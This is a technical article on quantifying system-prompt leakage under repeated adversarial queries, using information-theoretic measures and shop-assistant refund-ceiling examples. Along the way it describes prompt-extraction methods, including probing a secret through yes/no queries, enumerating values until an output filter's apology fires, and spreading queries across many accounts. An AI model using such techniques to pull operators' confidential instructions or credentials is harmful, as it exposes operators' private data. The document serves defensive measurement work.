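# Measuring how much of a hidden instruction leaks over repeated adversarial queries

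## Hidden instructions and why "leaked or not" is too coarse

A system prompt is text that the operator of a product built on a language model places before the user's messages in the model's context, which is the text the model uses to compose its reply. For example, a company that runs a shopping assistant on a rented model writes out what the assistant is for, how it should talk and what it must not promise, and its software adds those instructions to every conversation. System prompts are also called hidden instructions because the product does not show them to the user. But the replies depend on the hidden instruction, so many of them contain some evidence about its contents, and users can send as many messages as they like.

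Researchers who measure leakage try to quantify that evidence by estimating how far the replies narrow down the hidden text, or how much they raise an attacker's chance of guessing it. A common but much coarser test is to attack the product and have a person or a program mark the result "leaked" or "not leaked".

### What operators put in the prompt

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, compare the system prompt to the core logic of ordinary software and the model to the engine that executes it. They probed 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms and obtained hidden instructions from most of them. Every leaked prompt contained task descriptions and operating rules. About 5.1% also gave workflow details, such as which tools the model could call and with what inputs, 4.7% included material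 from private documents, and 2.9% contained developers' personal details, including home addresses. The worst category, at 1.6%, was working credentials such as API keys, which programs use like passwords to access other programs. In one popular travel planner, the developer had put the key to a mapping service in the prompt so that the model could look up routes. These shares describe public applications whose prompts leaked, and may be quite different for other systems, such as a bank's internal assistant.

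Operators have commercial and security reasons to keep all this private. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, point out that many products run on the same widely available models, so the prompt is often a greater competitive advantage than the model. OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* in its list of top risks. The entry gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit and a maximum loan. Someone who learns those limits knows which controls to try to bypass.

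The usual precaution is to tell the model to keep quiet. About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had done so, Yang and colleagues found, some of them in very emphatic terms. (That figure alone does not show how much such an instruction helps. For that one would also need the share among applications that did not leak.)

### What the attacker can do and see

Jiang and colleagues describe the attacker in a way that applies to most of this work. The attacker sends some number of queries, collects a reply to each, and uses any method to guess the hidden instruction from the replies. The attacker cannot inspect the model's weights or internal states. Yang and colleagues put no limit on the number of queries and let the attacker repeat them. Repetition helps because models usually choose their words with some randomness, so asking the same question ten times can give ten different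 replies, each adding a little more evidence about the instruction.

This attacker can use more than one account. Someone with fifty accounts, each limited to twenty messages, can send a thousand, so it makes sense to treat the thousand replies as one transcript, meaning everything the attacker has observed over all queries. The attacker may also be adaptive, choosing each query based on earlier replies. The queries need not look hostile. Jiang and colleagues tested one attack that reconstructs the prompt from replies to ordinary questions, such as those a new customer might ask about what the assistant can do.

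The attacker always sees the text of the replies, including refusals. Some services also return token probabilities, the numbers the model assigned to each word or word fragment as it wrote, or display the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, compared four views: text alone, text with token probabilities, text with reasoning, and all three together. Their experiments covered system-prompt extraction and two other kinds of attack. With text alone, an attacker needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Token probabilities cut that to about a hundred, and the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. They measured information about whether an attack succeeds, not about the wording of the prompt, so these counts do not convert directly into how much of a prompt has leaked. But the counts do show that a leakage figure is hard to interpret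 without a description of what the attacker could see.

### The model as a channel

The tools for measuring leakage come from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. Suppose a shop's assistant has a hidden instruction that sets a refund ceiling, the largest refund it may grant without asking a human. This ceiling is the secret, meaning the fact about the hidden instruction that the operator wants to protect. The attacker knows that it is one of 16 values, from 50 to 800 dollars in steps of 50, and considers them equally likely. The attacker's probabilities before seeing any replies, 1/16 for each value, are the prior.

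Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a secret S whose possible values s have probabilities p(s), it is

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s).$$

With 16 equally likely values, this comes to 4 bits. Halving the number of equally likely possibilities removes one bit of uncertainty, and it takes four halvings to get from 16 values to one. Some papers use natural logarithms instead of base 2, which gives the answer in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 4-bit ceiling is about 2.77 nats.

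The 4 bits depend on what the attacker believed at the start. An attacker who has worked in retail might give 100 dollars a probability of one half and spread the rest evenly over the other 15 values. The entropy before the first message would then be only about 2.95 bits, even though the model is the same.

Now the attacker asks whether a refund of 450 dollars would go through. The channel is the table of probabilities that gives, for each possible secret and each query, how likely each reply is. If the assistant always answers accurately, then for this query the table is very simple: "yes" is certain for the eight ceilings from 450 up, and "no" is certain for the eight below. Real replies are noisier. Perhaps the assistant gives the accurate answer only nine times in ten, whatever the ceiling. In either case the attacker updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each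 ceiling by the probability of the observed reply under that ceiling, and then rescaling so that the results add up to one:

$$p(s \mid \text{reply}) = \frac{p(s)\,p(\text{reply} \mid s, \text{query})}{\sum_{s'} p(s')\,p(\text{reply} \mid s', \text{query})}.$$

The result is the posterior, the attacker's probabilities after seeing the reply. Suppose the reply was "no":

| | Before the reply | After a "no", if replies are always accurate | After a "no", if replies are accurate 9 times in 10 |
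|---|---|---|---|
| Each ceiling from 50 to 400 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 11.25% |
| Each ceiling from 450 to 800 | 6.25% | 0% | 1.25% |
| Entropy | 4 bits | 3 bits | 3.47 bits |

The accurate reply leaks 1 bit and the noisy one leaks about 0.53 bits, so noise slows down an attacker who can ask again but does not stop them.

The same arithmetic defines "no leakage" exactly. If every reply is equally likely under all 16 ceilings, the posterior equals the prior and the attacker has learned nothing about the ceiling, however long the conversation. So a hidden instruction can shape every reply, for example its tone or language, and still leak nothing about one particular secret.

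### Where a yes/no verdict goes wrong

Kaneko and Baldwin state their theory in bits, but they counted a system-prompt attack as successful only if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. A paraphrase that restates every rule can score far below 0.80 and still give the attacker the refund ceiling. The cutoff would also count a near-perfect copy of the prompt with only the ceiling blanked out as a leak, even though all 4 bits of the one fact the operator cared about might still be secret.

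A small experiment shows that matching on exact wording can miss leaks. In *Hidden Context Exposure*, a post on a Taiwanese forum for IT workers, Eric (2026) placed an invented policy in four different parts of a model's context and asked the model twenty times, five per placement, to disclose it. A search for an exact code string from the policy flagged ten of the twenty replies, but a human reader found that nineteen correctly gave at least two of the policy's three facts. The search missed nine replies because the model had put formatting backslashes before the underscores in the string. The experiment tested one model with few runs, so the proportions mean little, but any exact-match test could fail in the same way.

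A refusal can also leak if its form or timing depends on the secret. Suppose the shop installs a filter that replaces any reply containing the true ceiling with a stock apology. The attacker gets the assistant to mention 50 dollars, then 100, then 150, and so on until the apology appears. The last number tried is the ceiling. The first try leaks about 0.34 bits on average. It rules out one candidate fifteen times in sixteen and reveals all 4 bits once in sixteen. Fifteen tries are always enough to find the ceiling. Yet no reply in the transcript contains it, and the filter's log records a prevented leak. Jiang and colleagues describe the same trick using a guess at the prompt instead of a number, and reproduced it in their experiments. The apology would leak nothing if it came equally often whatever the ceiling was.

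Some replies only rule out half the possible values. Nobody would mark a "no" to a 450-dollar refund as a leak of the system prompt, because it is ordinary customer service. But an attacker who gets accurate replies can ask next about 250 dollars, and after four such questions only one possible ceiling remains, even though each reply was judged "not leaked". A judge who read the four replies together could work out the ceiling by making the same inference as the attacker, but would have to count the remaining candidates to say how much had leaked after the second or third reply.

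Partial leaks of this kind also occur when nobody asks about the secret. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) put secrets in system prompts, had models write on unrelated tasks, and gave readers a two-way choice, where guessing scores 50%. Readers were right 72% of the time for jokes of three or four paragraphs by Claude Sonnet. If their errors fell evenly on both options, each joke leaked about 0.14 bits on average, which is more than zero but too little to call any single joke a leak. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) measures such unintended leakage in bits for each prompt.

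### OWASP's advice, and what it leaves to measure

OWASP says developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Credentials belong in systems that the model cannot read, and ordinary code outside the model should enforce permissions and limits. On this view, the real danger is that someone stored a password in the prompt or left a language model to decide who may do what, not that the prompt was disclosed. OWASP adds that attackers can almost certainly work out many of a prompt's rules just by using the application, even if they never see the exact wording.

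The list's 2026 edition, published in August (OWASP, 2026), renames the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and widens it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced with the OWASP project, lists developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy text alongside the system prompt. The new edition advises developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" (quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). According to SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, the category covers context that an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs, so it is broader than verbatim copying.

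This advice seems clearly right for credentials. An operator can move an API key into server code without losing anything, so there is no reason to leave it in the prompt, even if measured leakage is low.

Much of the rest has to stay in the prompt. Instructions about tone, which complaints to pass to a human, or when to use which tool work only if the model receives them. Jiang and colleagues note that the only way to guarantee perfect privacy for a prompt is to withhold it from the model, and that this defeats the purpose of writing one. The refund ceiling is an intermediate case. The shop can and should have its payment system enforce the limit, so that nobody gets a larger refund by persuading the assistant. But the assistant still has to tell customers yes or no, and those answers gradually reveal the ceiling.

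The operator is left with material that it must expose to some degree but would rather expose slowly. Assuming that all of it is discoverable is a sound basis for design, but doesn't help the operator decide whether the service should return token probabilities. It also doesn't help the operator work out whether last week's rewrite of the prompt increased or reduced leakage, or whether a cap of twenty messages per customer would delay a competitor for a year or an afternoon. These questions are about how fast the material leaks, so an operator can't answer them from records that only show that it leaked.

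Jiang and colleagues doubt that partial leakage can be quantified well. How much has leaked depends on what in the prompt counts as private, which is hard to define, and comparing a reply with the prompt by wording or general meaning does not resolve this. Their method uses a narrower test of whether a reply looks like one the model could have produced with no system prompt. The refund example avoids this problem only because it defines the secret and lists its 16 possible values before anyone sends a query.

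## Stating the secret and choosing a measure of leakage

The same transcript can yield almost any leakage figure unless the tester first fixes the secret and the attacker's prior, as the refund example did. The tester also has to choose a measure. Researchers have proposed more than eighty, and five of them cover most of what an operator wants to know about a hidden instruction. All five compare the attacker's position before and after the replies, but they differ in what they count as success for the attacker.

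### What counts as the secret

One hidden instruction contains many possible secrets. Suppose the shop's prompt holds a six-digit staff code, the refund ceiling, some rules about tone and complaints, and a paragraph pasted from a supplier's contract. The operator might want to protect any of these:

- The exact code. Five correct digits out of six may be worth nothing to the attacker.
- One rule, such as the ceiling. It has few possible values, and a close guess is nearly as useful as the right one.
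- The wording, if the operator worries about someone copying the text.
- What the prompt makes the model do. A competitor may only want an assistant that behaves the same way, so two differently worded prompts with the same effect count as the same secret.
- Whether the contract paragraph is in the prompt at all, which is a yes/no fact.

A transcript can leak all 4 bits of the ceiling and nothing about the code, so "the prompt leaked 4 bits" means little unless it specifies which secret was measured.

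The design of a test can also unintentionally reduce the number of possible secrets a reader has to distinguish. With the two-way choice in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, even a perfect reader could have demonstrated only 1 bit of leakage per trial, however much more the text revealed about the secret word. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* instead used random numbers whose length the attacker knows, so there are exactly 100 possible secrets for two digits and 10,000 for four.

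### What the attacker already believes

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) explain in *An axiomatization of information flow measures* that a prior can describe either the procedure that generated the secret or what the attacker knows about the population the secret came from. For a code that the tester drew at random, the procedure determines the prior, and every value is equally likely.

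People write rules and prose in predictable ways, though. Refund limits tend to be round numbers, and many system prompts open with much the same sentences. Suppose an attacker is already 90% sure that the shop's prompt forbids talk of competitors, and a reply then removes all doubt. The attacker's chance of guessing right rises only from 0.9 to 1, and the entropy falls by only 0.47 bits. A tester who started from 50% would record a drop of one full bit.

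An attacker's initial beliefs about the secret can also be wrong. For example, someone with last year's copy of the prompt may feel certain of a ceiling that has since changed. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone built a leakage metric for attackers whose information is inaccurate or outdated. For most tests, though, it is probably enough to state the prior and repeat the calculation for a better-informed attacker.

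### Mutual information, and Smith's objection to it

Write S for the secret and Y for the reply to some fixed query. (The same formulas work for a whole transcript if Y stands for everything the attacker observed.) Mutual information is the average fall in entropy:

$$I(S;Y) = H(S) - \sum_y p(y)\,H(S \mid Y=y).$$

Entropy is roughly the average number of yes/no questions an attacker would need to identify the secret, if the attacker could ask whether it belongs to any set of values. Mutual information is the average number of those questions that the reply saves.

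Mutual information is the traditional measure of leakage, and people still apply it to prompts. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), for example, defines total leakage as the mutual information between the secret and the transcript. But most attackers want to guess the secret and can't ask arbitrary yes/no questions about it. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) showed that mutual information can be a very poor guide to whether they will guess correctly.

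Smith compares two systems that hold the same kind of secret, for example a 128-bit key with every value equally likely. System A outputs the whole key if the key is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1. System B always outputs the last 17 bits of the key.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 16.17 bits | 17 bits |
| Entropy remaining, on average | 111.83 bits | 111 bits |
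| Chance that the attacker's first guess is right | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^111 |

By mutual information, B leaks slightly more than A, even though B's key remains practically impossible to guess and A reveals its entire key for one key in eight. This happens because mutual information is an average. For seven keys in eight, A's output rules out only the multiples of 8, which leaks about 0.19 bits. For the remaining one in eight, it reveals all 128 bits. The average is 16.17 bits, which is far from the amount leaked in either case.

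*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) explains why engineers accepted the average. Shannon's theory concerns the limit of many uses of a channel, where good and bad luck even out. But an attacker may see only one or a few outputs, and one lucky result may be enough.

Smith considers two other theorems that might justify using the entropy figure. The first gives a lower bound on the average number of guesses the attacker needs, which is about 2^110 for system A. That bound is correct, but a high average doesn't help an owner whose key the system has just displayed. The second, Fano's inequality, gives a lower bound on the chance that a single guess fails. It is close to the true value for system A but far too loose for other systems. If a program reveals 5 bits of a 32-bit number, for example, the inequality guarantees only that a guess fails at least 81% of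 the time, when the real failure rate is above 99.999999%.

### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's remedy was to measure the threat directly. The guessing probability before the reply is that of the likeliest secret. After the reply, it is the average chance that the attacker's new best guess is right:

$$V(S) = \max_s p(s), \qquad V(S \mid Y) = \sum_y \max_s p(s)\,p(y \mid s).$$

Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the reply raises it:

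$$L_{\min} = \log_2 \frac{V(S \mid Y)}{V(S)}.$$

System A raises the guessing probability from 1 in 2^128 to about 1 in 8, so it leaks about 125 bits, while System B still leaks 17 bits.

Language-model results show a related disagreement. For two-digit secrets held by Claude Opus 4.6, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* reports a decoder (a program trained to infer the secret from the model's replies) whose best guess was right every time. The guessing probability went from 1 in 100 to 1, which is the full 6.64 bits. The paper's entropy-based figure, however, still shows 2.06 bits of uncertainty remaining. That figure depends on how much probability the decoder put on each correct digit. A decoder that always ranks the right digit first, but gives it only about a 50% chance, never guesses wrong and still leaves about one bit per digit. (Each figure is the best over many prompts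 and decoders, so they may not come from the same configuration.)

Min-entropy leakage has limitations too. For example, it doesn't distinguish A from Smith's system C, which always reveals all but the last 3 bits of the key. Both give the attacker a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the key in one guess, so both leak 125 bits. If the attacker can make eight guesses, C is clearly worse, because the attacker can try every remaining possibility. But A may be worse if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, because its attacker knows whether they have the key and can avoid guessing when they don't. Smith concludes that a single number is unlikely to capture a range of threats precisely.

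A different problem is that, with a lopsided prior, min-entropy leakage can be zero even when an observation is informative. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, give the example of a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without. One person in 125 has the disease, so a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9.4%. But the best single guess is still "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. The measure can miss leakage from a hidden instruction in the same way when the secret is whether some rare passage is present.

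The logarithm can also make trivial leaks look large. The same 2014 paper gives the example of a database of 1,000 random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals one of them. The leak is 10 bits whether the attacker wants the entire database, where the chance of success rises from 1 in 2^10000 to 1 in 2^9990, or would settle for any one password, where it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. A report should therefore give the attacker's chance of success before and after the leak alongside the figure in bits.

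### Partial credit: g-leakage

Guessing the secret exactly, in one try, is only one way to profit from a hidden instruction. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst decide what the attacker is after. A gain function g(w, s) assigns a score to each guess w when the true secret is s. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the reply raises the best expected score:

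$$L_g = \log_2 \frac{\sum_y \max_w \sum_s p(s)\,p(y \mid s)\,g(w,s)}{\max_w \sum_s p(s)\,g(w,s)}.$$

If g is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, this is min-entropy leakage. To model an attacker who can try three codes before a lockout, let w be a set of three codes and let g be 1 if the true code is among them.

Now take a prompt with ten rules, each of which either allows or forbids some topic. The attacker considers all 1,024 combinations equally likely. The replies settle seven of the rules and say nothing about the other three. How much has leaked depends on what the seven rules are worth:

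| What the attacker gains from | Expected score before | After | g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rules right, otherwise nothing | 1/1,024 | 1/8 | 7 bits |
| At least seven rules right | 0.17 | 1 | 2.54 bits |
| The share of rules right | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.77 bits |

The value in the last row is small, even though the attacker has learned most of the prompt, because random guessing would already have got half the rules right, which left the score little room to grow. Here again, the before and after columns are more informative than the bits.

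Paraphrases can be scored in a similar way, with a gain that shrinks as the guess moves further from the true text. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, suggest a score that falls exponentially with distance. Suppose the prompt is one of four equally likely texts. Two express a strict refund policy in different words, and the other two express a lenient one. The attacker scores 1 for the exact text, 0.8 for the other text with the same meaning, and 0 for anything else. Before any reply, the attacker's best expected score is 0.45.

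A reply that reveals whether the policy is strict or lenient raises the score to 0.9, a leakage of 1 bit. Each policy has one version that begins with "You" and one that begins with "Always", so a reply that reveals only the first word raises the score to 0.5, a leakage of 0.15 bits. Mutual information and min-entropy leakage are 1 bit for both replies, since each reply narrows four texts to two, but the gain function assigns more leakage to revealing the policy than to revealing a stylistic detail.

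The drawback is that someone has to choose the 0.8. A tester can make leakage look larger or smaller by adjusting the scores, so it is best to fix them before collecting any replies.

### Maximal leakage: when the attacker's goal is unknown

Often the operator knows neither what the attacker wants nor what the attacker believes. Maximal leakage covers this case. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define it as the largest factor, in logarithms, by which the reply can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret, including randomized ones. That sounds impossible to compute, since there are infinitely many functions to try, but they prove that it reduces to a short formula:

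$$L_{\max} = \log_2 \sum_y \max_{s:\,p(s)>0} p(y \mid s).$$

The leakage is the logarithm of a sum over all possible replies, where each term is the reply's probability under the secret that makes it most likely. The prior matters only in determining which secrets are possible.

The most useful fact about maximal leakage is that it is an upper limit on g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function. Security researchers call this the "Miracle Theorem", although the proof is one line. In the numerator of the g-leakage formula, replace each p(y | s) by its largest value over all possible secrets. This can only increase the total, and gives

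$$\sum_y \max_w \sum_s p(s)\,p(y \mid s)\,g(w,s) \;\le\; \Big(\sum_y \max_{s'} p(y \mid s')\Big)\,\max_w \sum_s p(s)\,g(w,s).$$

Dividing by the last factor, which is the best expected score before the reply, leaves the sum inside the maximal leakage formula.

If the replies have a maximal leakage of 3 bits, no attacker's expected score can grow by more than a factor of 8. For a random four-digit code, one guess succeeds at most 8 times in 10,000, and ten guesses at most 80 times. The limit also covers secrets the operator never thought of. If the ceiling correlates with the shop's profit margin, the replies cannot raise anyone's chance of guessing the margin by more than the same factor. Issa and colleagues also show that a leakage of L bits raises the chance of guessing anything by at most 1 − 2^(−L), which is under 7 percentage points at 0.1 bits.

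Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be far larger. If a yes/no secret is equally likely to be either answer and a reply matches it 51% of the time, mutual information is about 0.0003 bits. Maximal leakage is about 0.029 bits, roughly a hundred times more, because it measures the rise in the attacker's chance of guessing the secret, from 50% to 51%. No fixed multiple of mutual information is always an upper limit on maximal leakage.

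Because maximal leakage is so general, it can be too high to be useful. If the secret is the complete wording and could be any text, then for almost every reply, some possible prompt contains an instruction to produce exactly that reply. Nearly every term in the sum is then close to 1, and the maximal leakage is close to the logarithm of the number of possible replies. The measure is informative only if the tester first narrows down the possible secrets, for instance to versions of the real prompt that differ in one rule.

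### Pointwise maximal leakage: judging a single reply

The measures so far average over the replies the attacker might receive, but an operator who monitors live conversations wants to know what one particular reply gave away. The obvious method, subtracting the entropy after the reply from the entropy before it, can give misleading results. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss a secret with three values, of probability 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. When an output rules out the likely value, the entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the calculated leakage is negative even though the attacker has learned something important.

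Saeidian and colleagues avoid this with pointwise maximal leakage, which depends on the secret whose probability grew by the largest factor:

$$\ell(y) = \log_2 \max_s \frac{p(s \mid y)}{p(s)}.$$

This measure can never be negative. In the three-value example, the probability of each surviving value rose from 1/16 to 1/2, so the output leaked 3 bits. Like maximal leakage, the measure is an upper bound for every gain function and every function of the secret, but only for this one reply. It does depend on the prior, so it is large when a reply reveals a secret that the attacker thought very unlikely.

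Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the average of 2^ℓ(y) over replies, so systems with the same maximal leakage can differ in how much individual replies leak. Saeidian and colleagues compare two systems, each with three equally likely secrets, three possible replies and a maximal leakage of exactly 1 bit. In one system, every reply leaks 1 bit. In the other, the three replies leak 1 bit, 0.58 bits and 1.58 bits, and the 1.58-bit reply, which occurs one time in six, reveals the secret outright. Saeidian and colleagues therefore propose guarantees that cap the pointwise leakage of every reply, or of all replies except a stated small fraction.

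### One channel, all five measures

Return to the shop. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the refund ceiling to 100, 200 or 400 dollars and thinks 100 is as likely as the other two together. The attacker asks about a refund of 300 dollars. The assistant sometimes answers and sometimes offers to check with a colleague:

| Ceiling | Prior | "Yes" | "No" | "Let me check" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
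| 200 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 400 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Largest in column | | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Multiplying each row by its prior and adding down the columns shows that "yes" occurs 1/8 of the time, "no" 1/2 and "let me check" 3/8. After a "yes", the ceiling is certainly 400. After a "no", it is 100 with probability 3/4 and 200 with probability 1/4. After "let me check", all three ceilings are equally likely.

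The secret's prior entropy is 1.5 bits. Its entropies after the three replies are 0, 0.81 and 1.58 bits, which average to exactly 1 bit when weighted by the probability of each reply. The mutual information is the difference, so the replies leak 0.5 bits.

Before the replies, the best guess is 100, which is right with probability 1/2. After the replies, the best guess is right with probability 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/8 = 5/8. The probability of a correct guess rises by a factor of 1.25, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32 bits.

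If the attacker gets full marks for guessing the right ceiling and half marks for guessing the next one up or down, the best expected score rises from 0.625 to 0.8125. The g-leakage is therefore log₂(0.8125/0.625), or about 0.38 bits.

Maximal leakage: the column maxima add up to 1.75, and the logarithm of that is 0.81 bits.

Pointwise, a "yes" leaks 2 bits, because the probability of 400 went from 1/4 to 1. A "no" leaks 0.58 bits and "let me check" leaks 0.42. (Subtracting entropies would have given "let me check" a leakage of −0.08.)

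The last column below repeats the calculation for an attacker who considers the three ceilings equally likely:

| Measure | Prior 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.50 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.32 bits | 0.81 bits |
| g-leakage, half marks for a near miss | 0.38 bits | 0.25 bits |
| Maximal leakage | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Pointwise: "yes" / "no" / "let me check" | 2 / 0.58 / 0.42 bits | 1.58 / 0.85 / 0.26 bits |

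Only maximal leakage stays the same when the prior changes. For every channel, min-entropy leakage reaches this maximum when the priors are equal. With the unequal prior, leakage reaches it for an attacker who values the secrets differently. If confirming a ceiling of 100 is worth half as much as confirming 200 or 400, perhaps because the attacker already gets refunds of 100 without trouble, the best expected score rises from 0.25 to 0.4375, a factor of exactly 1.75. Alvim and colleagues show in their 2014 paper that leakage always reaches the maximum when scores are inversely proportional to the prior. Scoring the cancer test this way raises its leakage from zero to 0.87 bits.

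### Which measure suits which secret

| Secret | Source of the prior | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| A random code or key | The procedure that drew it | Min-entropy leakage, or g-leakage with the number of tries the attacker gets |
| One rule with a few values | Values common in similar products | Guessing probability before and after; pointwise leakage for single replies |
| Several rules, or what the prompt makes the model do | Comparable prompts | g-leakage that counts rules or behaviors recovered |
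| The wording | Comparable prompts, including stock phrases | g-leakage with credit for close paraphrases |
| Whether a passage is present | How common such passages are | Maximal leakage, since min-entropy leakage can be zero when the passage is rare |
| Unknown to the operator | Only a list of possible prompts | Maximal leakage |

Mutual information is not in the table because it is rarely enough by itself to answer the operator's question. It is still useful for tracking total leakage, since it adds up over a series of queries.

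A common error is to put a uniform prior on text that people can guess. This can overstate how much of the text remains secret after an attack. If a tester treats a 50-word passage as 50 independent draws from a 10,000-word vocabulary, the passage holds about 664 bits. An attack that recovers half the words then appears to leave 332 bits secret, even if the passage is boilerplate and the attacker can fill in the rest from memory. The same prior also exaggerates leaks. A competitor who had a one-in-four chance of guessing the whole passage before sending any queries can increase that chance by at most a factor of four by seeing it.

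Another mistake is to choose a measure that hides rare but total leaks. Suppose one reply in a thousand prints the six-digit staff code and the rest reveal nothing about it. Mutual information is 0.02 bits, while min-entropy leakage and maximal leakage are both about 10 bits, because the probability of guessing the code has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand. These two measures show the leak only because the code has so many possible values. If the reply in a thousand instead prints the refund ceiling, which has 16 equally likely values, even maximal leakage is only about 0.02 bits. Issa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their model assumes a designer who can tolerate a revealing output if it is improbable enough. A shop whose customers can keep repeating a question cannot tolerate such an output. The pointwise leakage of the reply that prints the ceiling is the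 full 4 bits, so a tester should report the highest pointwise leakage and how often replies reach it.

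## Adding up leakage over many queries

A single reply from the shop's assistant may leak only a few hundredths of a bit, but an attacker can collect thousands of replies. Adding up the single-reply figures overstates the total when replies repeat one another. It can also understate the total if the attacker chooses each question based on the last answer.

### The chain rule and the ceiling

Write H(S | Y₁, …, Yₙ) for the entropy of the secret that remains, on average, after n replies. Total leakage is the starting entropy minus this remainder. Inserting the entropy after each intermediate reply splits the total into steps:

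$$I(S;Y_1,\dots,Y_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[H(S\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})-H(S\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_i)\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(S;Y_i\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1}).$$

This is the chain rule for mutual information. Each term is the information that one more reply gives an attacker who already has the earlier ones. The remaining entropy can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed H(S), however many replies the attacker collects. An attacker who uses four accurate answers to find the refund ceiling among 16 possible values gains 1 bit from each, and a fifth answer adds nothing.

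Suppose the attacker writes all the queries in advance and sends each one in a new conversation, so that each reply depends only on the secret and on chance. Then a reply can't add more than it would leak alone:

$$I(S;Y_i\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})=H(Y_i\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})-H(Y_i\mid S)\le H(Y_i)-H(Y_i\mid S)=I(S;Y_i).$$

The sum of the leakage from each reply is therefore an upper bound on the total leakage. Wu, Issa and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, call this kind of bound "weak" because the sum generally grows without limit as replies accumulate, while the true leakage stays below the entropy of the secret.

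A yes/no secret shows how far apart the two can get. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the shop's prompt tells the assistant to match competitors' prices, and starts at 50%. One particular question gets a reply that points to the truth 60% of the time, and the mistakes are independent from one conversation to the next. A single reply leaks 0.029 bits, which a tester could easily round down to nothing. But the attacker can ask again and go with the majority:

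| Replies | Sum of single-reply leakage | True mutual information | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| 25 | 0.73 bits | 0.49 bits | 85% |
| 101 | 2.93 bits | 0.92 bits | 98% |
| 201 | 5.84 bits | 0.99 bits | 99.8% |

The sum passes 1 bit at the 35th reply. A yes/no secret can't leak more than 1 bit, so the sum is no longer useful to the operator at that point, even though the attacker still has much to learn about the secret.

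Experiments with AI agents that talk to each other also tend to find most of the leakage early. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), agents had disclosed an average of 0.02 protected values per run after one turn and 0.32 after twenty. Of the 311 first-time disclosures, 188 came between the first turn and the third. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports that, for almost every model, leakage per turn in six-turn conversations peaked in the first turn or two and then declined.

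These curves are weak evidence that the secrets were running out, though, because the pace of disclosure also depends on what the other side asks. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, 25.9% of turns that asked an agent to confirm something led to disclosures, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. Another 69 first-time disclosures came between turns 10 and 20, after a lull, so a tester who stopped at turn 10 would have missed more than a fifth of the total.

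### How fast the rest of the secret goes

In the table, the uncertainty that remains after 25, 101 and 201 replies is about 0.51, 0.08 and 0.009 bits, so it shrinks roughly exponentially. The rate depends on how easily the attacker can tell two secrets apart from their replies. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of each reply under two different secrets, their Chernoff information is

$$C(P_1,P_2)=-\min_{0\le\lambda\le 1}\log_2\sum_y P_1(y)^{\lambda}\,P_2(y)^{1-\lambda}.$$

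The sum measures how much the reply distributions under the two secrets overlap. If the distributions are identical, the sum equals 1 for every λ and the Chernoff information is zero. If the two secrets have no possible replies in common, the Chernoff information is infinite and one reply is enough to identify the secret.

Wu and colleagues proved that mutual information, maximal leakage and several related measures all approach their limits at the same exponential rate. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, extended the result to a broad class that also includes min-entropy leakage and, subject to some technical conditions, g-leakage. If Lₙ is the leakage after n independent replies to the same query and L∞ is its limit, then for large n

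$$L_\infty-L_n\approx 2^{-n\,C_{\min}},$$

up to factors that change much more slowly than the exponential. Here C_min is the smallest Chernoff information between any two secrets that the replies can distinguish at all. (For some measures in the class, Taylor and colleagues prove only that the gap closes at least this fast.)

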